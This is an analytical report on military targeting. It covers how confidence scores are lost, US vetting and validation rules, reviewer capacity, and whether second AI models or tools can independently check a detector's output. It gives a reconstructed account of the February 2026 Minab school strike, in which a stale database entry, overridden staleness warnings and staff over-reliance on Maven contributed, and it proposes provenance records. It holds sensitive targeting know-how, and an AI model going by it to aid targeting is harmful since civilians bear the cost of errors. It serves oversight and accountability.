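A detector's score expresses a degree of confidence, but somebody usually converts it to a yes before it reaches the commander. Suppose that 120 of the 376 flags have high scores and that 108 of those are military. The other 256 only just cleared the threshold, and 72 of them are military. The commander has enough aircraft for 120 sites. If the folders still contain the scores, staff can choose the 120 highest-scoring sites, of which 12 will not be military. If every folder just says "military site", staff will choose on other grounds, such as each site's supposed importance. Unless those grounds happen to favour the real military sites, about 63 of the 120 chosen will not be military.

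Rounding does more damage when a plan depends on several claims. The case for attacking the warehouse may require that it stored ammunition, that the ammunition is still there and that only soldiers work inside. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all three are true is only 51 per cent. Each office can reasonably treat its own claim as probable, but when they all pass their claims on as facts, the plan looks certain even though it has only about an even chance of being right.

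Verbal estimates have the same weakness. In the US intelligence agencies' standard vocabulary, "likely" can mean a probability as low as 55 per cent. If three independent claims each have that probability, the chance that all three are true is about 17 per cent.

The national database described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 instruction had a field for confidence. Unless an analyst chose a level by hand, the system entered "Truth Cannot Be Judged", so later readers couldn't tell whether an analyst had made that judgement or skipped the field. Staff also have to fill in a field on possible civilian harm before vetting starts. They write "none identified at this time" if they have noticed nothing obvious, which doesn't mean anyone has confirmed that the building is free of civilians.

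One rule in the instruction does keep a guess from being treated as fact. Staff may attach an online account to a named person only once they are reasonably certain it belongs to that person. Until then they must develop the account as a separate target, because its user could be one individual, several people or an organisation. There is no comparable rule for a building whose use someone has inferred from its roof.

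### Vetting and validation in US procedure

Before a site can become a target under the 2016 instruction, it goes through a quality review, vetting and validation. The joint force's own staff carry out the quality review, which must be independent of the nomination. They check that the folder is complete and properly documented, and if it isn't, they return it to whoever nominated or developed the site, with detailed reasons. They should also hold back any folder unless it includes statements on possible civilian harm and on the intelligence that would be lost by attacking.

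Vetting is the work of the intelligence agencies. The standard participants are the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the NGA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. They examine nine elements:

1. the target's name and identifier
2. its location
3. the code for its function
4. its physical description
5. an account of what it does for the enemy
6. its significance to the enemy's wider system
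7. its critical parts
8. the expected effect of acting against it
9. the sources for all of this

Nobody may change the file while the agencies are voting. An agency can concur, concur with comments, "nonconcur" or abstain, and it must give reasons if it nonconcurs. It abstains if it lacks the expertise or the intelligence to check what the site does. For a specialised agency, this includes having no original reporting of its own. This condition protects against false corroboration by stopping an agency from endorsing a claim it knows only from somebody else's report. The joint force may not record a missing vote as an abstention. It must document its attempts to get the vote and tell the validating officer that none arrived.

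These rules can still produce agreement based on little evidence. Each agency votes on the accuracy of the description within its own discipline. In the warehouse case, the NSA has intercepted nothing and the CIA has no informant, so both abstain. The NGA looks at the imagery and concurs. The DIA also concurs, based on a database entry that an analyst made from the same imagery. The record shows two votes in favour and none against, but nobody has added independent evidence. The NGA also runs Maven's computer-vision models, so its vote on a site that Maven flagged is an independent check only if its analysts use something besides the images the models processed.

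Operations staff and lawyers validate targets twice, first to make them available for planning and again when staff propose engaging them. A lawyer advises, and the commander or a delegated senior officer decides.

| Question | Who checks it | What sends the target back or off the list |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the entity named in the file? | Quality reviewers, then the agencies | An incomplete or badly documented folder |
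| What does it do? | The agencies, each from its own intelligence | A significant change in function, once observed, means new vetting |
| Where is it? | The agencies; certified analysts measure the exact aimpoint | An aimpoint error, which means deleting the point and creating a new one |
| Is the information current? | The joint force | Intelligence older than the command's limit |
| What are the sources? | Quality reviewers, then the agencies | Missing source documentation |
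| Is it lawful and useful to attack? | Operations staff, a lawyer and the validating officer | A finding that it is not a valid military target |

The last column leaves out a vote against the description because that vote doesn't stop anything by itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write in their 2018 doctrine that the agencies' answers do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target. The answers are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty, and the agencies do not share responsibility for the strike.

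Commanders may also skip vetting. In their 2016 instruction, the Joint Chiefs strongly warn against this because it may significantly increase operational risk. They also acknowledge, in bold type, that carelessness in developing targets can, in extreme cases, cause strategic damage to the United States and its allies (quoted in Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*). Their 2018 doctrine is more relaxed about skipping vetting, because vetting every target would strain the agencies and take effort away from high-risk sites and those that may have both civilian and military uses.

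Concentrating scarce reviewers on risky cases makes sense only if someone can tell which cases are risky, and a folder with a confident, well-written but wrong description doesn't look risky. The warehouse would go to the agencies if the entry in its folder still read "possible depot, from imagery", but might not if the entry were just "arms depot".

The 2016 instruction has a related exemption from vetting for military units, personnel and equipment that clearly perform a military function by their nature. The exemption makes sense because few objects that look like tanks are anything else, but it also means that a mistaken label can remove the check that would have caught it. If software labels a water tanker as a missile launcher and an analyst agrees, the tanker becomes exempt. The Joint Chiefs also accept that, in a crisis, forces may attack targets that nobody has vetted or developed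 to the normal standard. They ask those forces to keep a list of sensitive places to avoid, which protects only the places that someone has already identified.

### What the final approval cannot recover

By the time the warehouse reaches the commander as one line in a brief, it is already treated as a depot. The questions still open are ones such as whether a smaller bomb would do or whether the attack could wait until the street is empty.

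Other questions would test whether the target is a depot, such as how old the newest image is, how the first entry was worded and why an agency disagreed. The answers may be in the folder but not in the brief, and staff can look them up if the commander asks and there is time. It is harder to establish whether two reports came from one original, because someone has to trace each report back through other organisations. A later section covers the records that would make this possible.

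Some information will not be in the folder. If the software did not store its score or its second-best label, they no longer exist. The folder also lacks the precision of the whole search, which can only be calculated from all 376 flags together. A commander who sees 12 well-presented targets therefore cannot know that they came from a list that was 52 per cent civilian. The folder for this warehouse also cannot show that the detector missed the real depot two streets away.

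Fresh evidence, such as from a new reconnaissance flight, can make up for much of this. It may be the best remedy when the target is a fixed building and the commander is willing to wait. But collecting it takes aircraft and time that other targets also need, and the commander must first have a reason to doubt the brief. By the time the commander sees the brief, the staff have usually removed the uncertain wording that would have raised that doubt.

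### How many people the checking takes

If one reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target, vetting 1,000 targets a day takes 500 person-hours, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. If four agencies each spent half an hour per target, vetting would take 250 people. Half an hour is also little time for a reviewer who has to open the images, compare dates and trace two or three reports to their origins.

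A major military power could assemble a team of 63 trained people, though that is a large team. The existing US procedure is designed for far fewer candidates. The 2016 instruction gives the agencies ten working days to respond and suggests about 20 candidates per vetting session. At 1,000 candidates a day, 50 sessions would have to start every day, and 10,000 candidates would be waiting for an answer at any time. Commands can request expedited vetting within 48 hours, but they must cite a specific need, such as an attack expected within days, and may not use it to speed up routine work.

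RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* cites one European general who hopes to identify 3,000 targets a day. Spending half an hour on each would require about 188 reviewers. JAPCC's *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, from a NATO-affiliated centre for the study of air power, argues that the alliance cannot handle even hundreds of targets a day. It proposes digital systems and AI that could increase capacity more than tenfold without adding human targeteers. If the same staff handled ten times the targets, human attention would fall from 30 minutes per target to three, which is long enough to read a summary. The plan is therefore safe only if software can do the checking as well as the typing and searching.

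Forces can also vet targets in advance. RUSI cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the war against Iran and writes that this scale was possible only because of data gathered over decades. Israel "banks" targets before a conflict, using databases with AI features that track and update thousands of them. Before any of those targets became urgent, ten people spending 30 minutes on each could review 1,000 in a little over six working days.

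Building a bank of targets in advance leaves more time to vet each one, but the data can go out of date. Rechecking 10,000 targets every month at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, the work of about 31 full-time people, which is not prohibitive. That estimate leaves out the satellites and aircraft needed to take new pictures. These may be the main limit, because without new pictures analysts could only reread the old ones.

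Vetting seems to take little time for what it achieves in the worked example. Reviewing all 376 flags takes 188 hours and, with independent evidence, removes 176 civilian sites from the list, roughly one per hour of work. It also removes nine real targets, which is a military disadvantage. If reviewers don't have 188 hours, they could check 60 flags chosen at random. In 30 hours, and with reliable evidence about each site, they could estimate the precision of the whole list to within about 12 percentage points. The commander could then judge whether to trust the list at all, but wouldn't know which of the remaining flags were wrong.

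The UK Defence Journal reports that the team building Britain's Digital Targeting Web, a project to connect sensors with the people and weapons that act on them, had adopted the principle that such checks can also make targeting faster. RUSI's researchers reject this and compare legal and ethical checks to friction, which cannot speed up a moving object. The comparison holds for a single target but is less apt for a whole campaign, since removing a civilian site from the list also saves the aircraft and munitions that an attack on it would have used.

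### Whether AI can do the vetting

If people are too slow to check a program's output, other software could check it, and companies already sell tools for part of this job. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a "collateral concern check" that Palantir demonstrated in June 2025. The program searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other signs of civilians. It always consults the no-strike list, and the customer decides which other data to include, how far to search and how often to repeat the check. An optional AI feature scans less structured material, such as aid workers' reports, photographs and social media posts, and a person confirms or rejects what it finds.

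This approach has an advantage over asking another analyst to look at the same image because it adds separate evidence. Palantir's engineers acknowledge that the no-strike list can be out of date, and a recent video of children outside a building could correct it. Parents' photos of a school play are also largely independent of a satellite detector's mistakes about roofs, so they can help catch those mistakes. Few staffs could search that much material by hand in the time available.

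However, there is little evidence of how well the tool works. The vendor described it at a trade event and gave no error rates. The tool is also better at flagging possible civilians than at ruling them out. If it finds a clinic, staff can look more closely, and a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. If it finds nothing, the building may be free of civilians, or the area may have no electricity, no mobile signal and no aid workers to write reports. Staff who skip their own review whenever the tool finds nothing may therefore proceed only because data is missing.

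Language models could also help by checking the folder itself for inconsistencies. They might flag an image older than the command allows, coordinates that lie in a different village from the one named in the text, or two reports that cite the same photograph. A folder that is consistent but wrong would pass this check, because the model has no evidence about the building from outside the folder.

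The hardest task to hand over to a second model is judging what the site is, and the value of that check depends on whether the second model's errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the second model also wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian sites. If its errors are independent, it will accept only about 4 of the 196 false flags. If both models misidentify the same barns and fuel tanks, it might accept 176. Its accuracy across all 9,800 civilian sites is 98 per cent in both cases, so the usual test result cannot show whether the check is very good or nearly worthless.

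A second model is an independent check if the first model's mistake about a civilian site does not make the second more likely to be mistaken about it too. Buying the second model from a different company does not ensure this, because both companies may have trained on the same labelled images and both models may receive the same picture. Viveros Álvarez, a lawyer who served on a UN advisory body on AI, notes in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) that developers increasingly train one model on data generated by another. If the second model were trained this way, it would learn the first one's labelling mistakes and then appear to confirm them.

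The second model is more likely to be independent of the first if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as radio emissions or traffic over several weeks, and if its developers trained it on labels that people had confirmed on the ground. It should also reach its answer without seeing the first model's. Even then, both models can be wrong. For example, both might mistake a guarded food store with lorries arriving at night for a military one. The same conditions apply to human reviewers, who may also defer to a machine's answer once they have seen it, as a later section discusses.

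Viveros Álvarez doubts that success rates can settle such questions, because some systems keep learning and their error rates change. That is a good reason to freeze each version and retest it after every change, which armed forces can require. It is harder to answer her other objection, that even a small margin of error puts many lives at risk when software proposes targets at an unprecedented rate. At the 90 per cent precision that good vetting achieves in the example, a force that attacked 1,000 sites a day would hit about 100 wrong ones.

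Staff can test for independence directly by taking sites that the first model flagged and people later confirmed to be civilian, and counting how many the second model rejects. The set need not be large. Out of 30 such sites, a model that rejects 90 per cent of the first one's errors would reject about 27, while one that shares most of those errors would reject about three. Assembling the set is difficult because someone has to establish what each building was, and armed forces rarely investigate sites that they decided not to attack.

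## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were attacking the neighboring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school stood on land that had once been part of the base, and the US had never updated its target records to show the change.

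Satellite images of the site, videos of the attack and photographs of missile fragments are public, so anyone can check part of this story. Public accounts of what happened inside the US military come mainly from unnamed officials. Bloomberg carried out two of the main investigations, which appeared in the Los Angeles Times as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) in June and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) in September. CNN reported separately that commanders had overridden warnings about old data.

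### From naval base to school

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website, according to the title of The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A satellite image from December 2025, less than three months before the attack, showed dozens of people playing in the yard, according to LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν*, a Greek account of CNN's reporting.

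Some US analysts noticed the change. People familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that in 2019 one of them noted it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official database US forces use to develop targets. Accounts differ on how clear the note was. The Los Angeles Times wrote in June that the analyst had noted "changes at the site", but a letter from senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites press reports that the analyst thought the site had become a school. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person.

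People who opened the MIDB entry after 2019 therefore saw the building listed as an IRGC facility, with no sign that a colleague had questioned that classification. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the entry.

MIDB dates from the 1980s and is often updated by hand. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is years late, and US doctrine revised in April 2026 still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists. If it recorded the school as a military building, a search of those lists would probably not have protected the school, because the search would have relied on the same record.

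Old pictures are only part of the explanation. Targeting officials were reportedly using imagery last updated seven years earlier, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the separate entrance and the football pitch were there. If that figure is right, the images may have shown a site that looked very unlike a naval base, paired with a description written before the fence went up. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old, which would fit an old description with newer pictures.

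### The rush to prepare targets

Before the war, analysts began to update the Iranian target records but did not finish. They reportedly started with mobile targets and the most threatening sites, leaving fixed places such as the Minab compound until later. Such work is slow. US intelligence agencies set out in 2017 to update several thousand old targets in North Korea, and updating the critical information alone took more than a year.

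The system staff used to develop targets displayed warnings that some Iranian records were years old and needed rechecking. Adding a flagged site to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, according to LiFO. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

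If this account is right, people with the authority to stop the process knew that the data was unreliable, but they may still not have known that one of the buildings was a school. A warning that a record is old does not show what has changed, and if many of the records carried one, it could not have distinguished Minab from the rest. Whoever received the target next would have seen that a senior officer had approved it.

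The site, still classified as an IRGC facility, then went into Maven with other candidates. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the IRGC's navy was a high priority. The school site came out among the recommended targets for the first day. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing such lists and assessing how each target fitted the operation's aims. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. With more time, staff would have had more chances to open a recent image of Minab, though nobody can be sure they would have done so.

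The same officials said some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but did not make clear why. The expectation was dangerous because an officer who sees no alert and believes the software has checked a record's age will probably not look it up, whereas one who knows that nobody has checked it may do so. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and confidence in its military classification stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express.

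The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg are hard to reconcile. If one system was already warning that records were out of date, it is odd that staff were counting on Maven to do so. Perhaps senior officers overrode the warnings in the first system and the people working in Maven never saw them. The outlets' sources may also have been describing different groups of staff.

Vetting by the intelligence agencies, which is optional under US doctrine, was one of two other reviews that might have caught the mistake. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started the formal vetting process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Vetting a thousand first-day targets would have taken a large team, but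 suitable images already existed for Minab, at least.

The other was a review by specialists in civilian harm, whose work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target. No such specialist looked at the Minab site, officials told Bloomberg. Centcom had cut its team from ten people to one and kept it out of planning. The review was not mandatory, though it had become routine. The Los Angeles Times reported in September that it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. But a review would have had a specialist look for civilians there, and the school was not hard to find.

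### The attack and the death toll

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, the start of the Iranian working week. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that at least six strikes hit the naval compound and that a seventh appears to have hit the school directly. It also cites CNN's report that Centcom had built the target coordinates from outdated information. Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, according to Just Security. Just Security counts three missiles, officials in the Pentagon inquiry spoke of two, and Airwars (2026) counts at least two, which also hit a pharmacy next door.

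A Tomahawk flies to the coordinates that planners give it, so the missiles' precision did not protect the pupils. According to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, photographs of fragments are consistent with a Tomahawk, but CNN could not confirm that the fragments came from the school. Neither Iran nor Israel is known to have Tomahawks.

Counts of the dead vary. The lowest count of children killed comes from the publisher Femena, in its note introducing Mohammadi's *The Children of Minab* (2026), a translated Iranian newspaper report.

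| Source | Killed in all | Children or pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Amnesty International, in Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Just Security | At least 165 | No separate figure |
| Femena, in Mohammadi | 168 | 110 |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Los Angeles Times, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |

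Some of the differences between the counts may come from the number 168, which Femena gives as the total and Iranian state media give as the number of children. Somebody may have applied it to the wrong group. Most of the other totals are between about 150 and 170, and most of the separate counts of children are close to 120.

### The investigations and the unreleased report

In the first weeks, insiders disagreed about what planners had thought the building was. One unnamed person said that US forces had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was on the target list but did not know whether planners had confused the two, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later accounts agree that planners believed it was an IRGC facility. The early disagreement is a reason to be cautious about any detail that rests on one or two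 anonymous sources.

An unnamed US official said in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to Michigan Public (2026). The outlet also reported that the military had opened a formal investigation, in which investigators would interview planners, commanders and the people who carried out the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead the investigation. The general submitted his findings to Centcom in April.

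Centcom did not order the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources called omitting it unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They also said that Centcom let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. However, a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay after April was needed to examine failures that went back years.

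The Pentagon has apparently still not released the report, even after the November midterm elections. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been all but complete for several months. In mid-October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold it until after the elections at the earliest, though nobody had set a date, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. In July he conceded that old intelligence or a US mistake was possible, but doubted that any report could be conclusive.

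In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times. The report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House did not respond to the finding on verification. Its spokeswoman said that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", as quoted in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

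### The dispute over AI's part

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that it probably reflected a common human failing in war. The site's history supports this view, since people had classified the compound as military years earlier and the fence was up before Project Maven began in 2017. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that database errors can lead a military to strike the wrong building without AI.

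Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, also put the responsibility on people. He told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

The officials who told Bloomberg in September about over-reliance on AI said that some staff had trusted the software to catch errors, and that this, together with the rush and the cuts, had helped an old error survive. They did not say that Maven had mistaken a school for a base. The public evidence for the old error is much stronger than the evidence for over-reliance, because satellite images confirm that the site had changed, while the claim about over-reliance depends on interviews that outsiders cannot read.

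Public discussion has also confused Maven with Claude, the language model it then included. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but officials cited by The New York Times said Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Defense One (2026) also objects to a description of Claude as integrated into core operational decisions. None of these accounts connects Claude to the Minab entry.

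A Palantir spokesperson, quoted by the Los Angeles Times in September, denied that the company was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and said there was no evidence that its software was to blame. The company has an interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its contracts confirmed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often understand them differently from how they are described in the contract. Even if a contract settles who is responsible for bad data, an officer using the software may not know whether anyone has checked it.

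After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for anything that would disqualify a target. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, or how many errors they had missed. The addition suggests that Maven had not been doing what Centcom staff expected of it, at least not in this form, although it was technically possible.

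Whether the new functions would have saved the school depends on which data they can access. Without access to the tool that held the 2019 remark, they would have had to find the school in images or public sources. A language model's reading of the images would have been unreliable, judging by the Vals AI tests, in which models gave conflicting answers about this same school.

### Why an explanation would not have revealed the error

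Suppose an officer had asked why Maven recommended the Minab site, and the software had given a complete and accurate explanation. The actual reasons for the recommendation are not public, but the explanation might have been that the database lists an IRGC naval facility there, the IRGC's navy is a priority for the first day, and a Tomahawk can destroy a building of that size. The officer could have checked each statement against the records and found it correct. The recommendation followed sensibly from a database entry that was wrong about the building.

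Such an explanation could even have made the officer more confident. Explanations are useful for detecting when a system has relied on weak evidence, such as treating a roof's shape as proof that a building is a depot. Here the evidence was false, but it would have strongly supported the system's answer if it had been true.

This explanation names the database entry as its main reason, which could prompt a careful officer to ask how old the entry was and what it was based on. To find out, the officer would need the entry's provenance, including its dates and sources, which the explanation doesn't provide. According to CNN, senior commanders already knew that much of the data was old.

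The missing link was between the analyst's remark and the MIDB entry. The United States gives every potential target an identifying number in its "basic encyclopedia" of sites. If the remark had gone into the database under the site's number, everyone who later opened the entry could have seen it, including the staff who reviewed the building after 2019 and those who loaded it into Maven. The link would also have had to carry any new doubt about the site to target lists that already included it.

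An automated comparison with public maps could have raised the same doubt without the analyst. Some targeting experts propose this, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June. Such a comparison would help most with places that have an online presence, as this school did, and much less in areas that few people have mapped.

Commanders in a hurry could also have overridden the analyst's remark. But that would have meant approving a strike on a building that one of their own analysts had questioned, which is harder than dismissing a notice that a record is old.

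## What a traceable record would contain

In 2019 an American analyst noted a change at the Minab school site, but nothing linked the note to the database entry that targeteers later used. Tracing an output depends on such links. Separate offices usually hold the records of a machine's data, its software and what people did with its output, so every image, software run and approval needs its own number that people can use to refer to it in other records.

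### Data, model and decision

| Record | What it holds | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Source, collection date, last check, edits | How old is the newest picture of this building? |
| Model | Version, training data, test results, settings | Has anyone tested this version on terrain like this? |
| Decision | Who saw, changed, approved or disputed the output, and when | Did the agency that objected ever withdraw its objection? |

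The data record has to list the collection date separately from the dates of later processing and writing, because an entry can be years newer than the image it is based on. The date of the last check is when someone last compared the entry with newer evidence, which may never have happened for some entries.

The model record should cover the whole search as well as the single output. A search's precision can't be worked out from one folder, but if each folder cites the search's reference number, a reader can look up how many sites the software flagged and what a check of a sample found. The record should also describe how people labelled the training data. *Explainable AI*, a general survey (Long, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lists the reasons for data labels among the things that developers should document. If labellers were told to mark every guarded yard as military, a reviewer who reads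 those instructions can predict that the model will mistake guarded civilian yards for military ones. Test results are easier to use when everyone measures them the same way, and the NGA has set out to develop a consistent method for evaluating imagery models, according to SpaceNews.

The decision record should include what reviewers had on their screens. If an analyst saw only a dot on a map, a log entry reading "approved" would wrongly suggest that she had weighed the detector's score of 0.64. The record should also keep any objections, even after someone has overruled them.

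Targeting software often consists of several programs, each working on the previous one's output. In the 2025 white paper *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, Anneken, Burkart and colleagues at the German sensor maker Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB include monitoring, auditing and logging in traceability. They write that users need to understand the layers of such a system both individually and in combination, and call this highly challenging. A log kept only at the final screen would miss anything the tracking or ranking software had already dropped.

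### What language models add

When a language model writes a summary, the record also needs the exact prompt, any standing instructions from developers, the documents the model received and the text it produced. Many such systems first search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. FINOS's *Providing Citations and Source Traceability for AI-Generated Information*, guidance from an open-source software foundation for the finance industry, calls for an auditable link between each retrieved passage and the part of the answer based on it.

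With that link, a reviewer who reads "two sources confirm that the warehouse holds ammunition" can open both passages and may find that they come from the same document. The link doesn't guarantee that a passage supports the sentence, so someone still has to read the passage. Nor can a reviewer use the links to find documents the model never received. If the search gives the model only the five best matches and a report calling the building a food store ranks sixth, the summary will leave that report out, though every citation may still be correct. The record should therefore include the search terms, the cut-off and the documents ranked just below the cut-off.

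The record has to contain the model's original answer, because staff who ask again later may get a different one. A language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and usually picks one at random in proportion to them. If "depot" has a probability of 60 per cent and "warehouse" 40 per cent, about four runs in ten will use "warehouse", and the sentences that follow may differ too. Operators can set the software to always take the most probable option, but small rounding differences between computers can still reverse a near tie. The answer may also change because the vendor has updated the model or someone has added documents to the collection. Pangea Research, a site on open-source intelligence, points out that the wording of the prompt matters too. A rerun that gives the same answer does not count as a second source, because it draws on the same documents.

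### A common vocabulary for provenance

Offices that keep their own logs need a shared way to describe them. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published one in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, define three basic types:

- An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as an image, a report or a label.
- An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Running a detector is one example, and editing a file is another.
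- An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. Agents can be people, organisations or running software.

Links between them record what happened. In PROV's notation, a detector's work on a satellite image might look like this:

```
used(run7, image)
wasGeneratedBy(flag, run7)
wasAssociatedWith(run7, detector_v3)
wasDerivedFrom(flag, image)
```

An entity's main features are fixed, so a changed document becomes a new entity, linked to the old one as a revision. When an analyst shortens "possible depot, from imagery" to "arms depot", the record keeps both versions and the analyst's name. An agent, such as a program, can also act on behalf of another agent, who then keeps some responsibility for the result. A force could use this to link every software run to a responsible person.

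PROV separates using something from deriving something from it. In Moreau and Missier's example, a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas has used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Software can log that a language model received ten documents, but nobody can directly observe which of them influenced a given sentence. PROV leaves it to others to decide when a derivation exists. For safety checks it is better to follow the broader "used" links, because missing an affected file can lead to deaths, while rechecking an unaffected one takes half an hour.

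In PROV, a set of provenance statements can be an entity, called a bundle, with its own author and date. This lets a reader check who wrote the history of a report, which is useful when that history comes from an ally. But PROV is only a vocabulary, and most of its details are optional, including times, so a file can follow the standard and still omit the date of an image. An armed force would have to require such fields itself.

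### Three queries

The table below is an example record for the invented warehouse on the edge of town. Each row describes one entity, and the third column lists what its maker used to produce it.

| Item | Content | Made from | Maker and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Satellite picture | – | Satellite operator, 2016 |
| Report A | "Storage site, probably military" | Image | Imagery analyst, 2019 |
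| Flag | "Possible depot", score 0.64 | Image | Detector, March 2025 |
| Report B | "Ammunition storage" | Flag | Allied service, June 2025 |
| Report C | Crates unloaded at night | A driver's account | Intelligence officer, August 2025 |
| Label | "Arms depot" | Reports A, B and C | Targeteer, January 2026 |
| Warehouse file | Proposes the warehouse as a target | Label | Targeteer, January 2026 |
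| Lorry park file | "Vehicles serving an ammunition store" | Report B | Targeteer, February 2026 |
| Bridge file | "Supply route to arms depot" | Label | Targeteer, February 2026 |
| Brief | One line for the commander | Warehouse file | Planner, March 2026 |

A backward query shows what the label is based on. Software starts at the label and follows the third column until it reaches items with no earlier source. The label leads to the three reports. Report A leads to the image, Report B leads to the flag and then the image, and Report C leads to the driver. The label is therefore based on one ten-year-old image and one driver's account of crates. Someone who read only the latest entries would have seen dates from 2025 and 2026, not the date of the image.

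A common-ancestor query counts the separate sources behind a set of reports. Software lists the origins of each report and looks for overlaps. Reports A and B share the 2016 image, while Report C has no origin in common with either, so the folder holds three reports from two sources. An earlier section showed how much a mistake in this count can inflate the probability that a site is military. Reports A and B differ slightly as evidence because an analyst and a detector read the image separately, but neither could have detected anything that happened after 2016.

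The query finds only shared records, so it can miss other shared causes of error. Suppose the driver's description of his crates was influenced by a café rumour that the building was a depot, and the rumour had started with someone who read Report A. The driver's account would then depend partly on Report A, but no link in the record would show this.

A forward query starts from an item that has turned out to be wrong. Suppose an analyst discovers that the 2016 picture has the wrong coordinates and shows a similar building in the next village. Software follows the links forward from the picture and finds Report A, the flag, Report B, the label, three target files and the brief. A text search for the picture's number would probably find only Report A and the flag, because only they cite it directly. It would miss the files on the lorry park and the bridge, which don't mention a satellite picture.

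### Getting a correction to every file

Finding the affected files is useful only if someone then acts on them. A workable procedure could run as follows:

1. The office that owns the image marks it as withdrawn and gives the time and reason. It keeps the image, because investigators may need to see what people relied on.
2. Software marks all eight dependent items as in doubt.
3. It alerts their owners, starting with targets that a commander has approved or that a unit is preparing to attack. Nobody may approve or strike those targets until an owner has responded, unless a named commander overrides the hold and records why.
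4. Each owner decides whether the remaining evidence is enough, then keeps, revises or withdraws the item.
5. Allies and units with copies outside the system receive the correction and confirm that they have it.

The fourth step needs a person to judge whether the remaining evidence is enough. The driver's account still supports the warehouse file, and it may or may not be sufficient. Only the claim from Report B still supports the lorry park file, so its owner should probably withdraw the file.

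Forces would also need a way to pass on doubts like the one in the analyst's note about Minab when nobody has withdrawn the item. An alert that reads only "a colleague questions this description, see note" is weaker than a withdrawal, but a reviewer can act on it.

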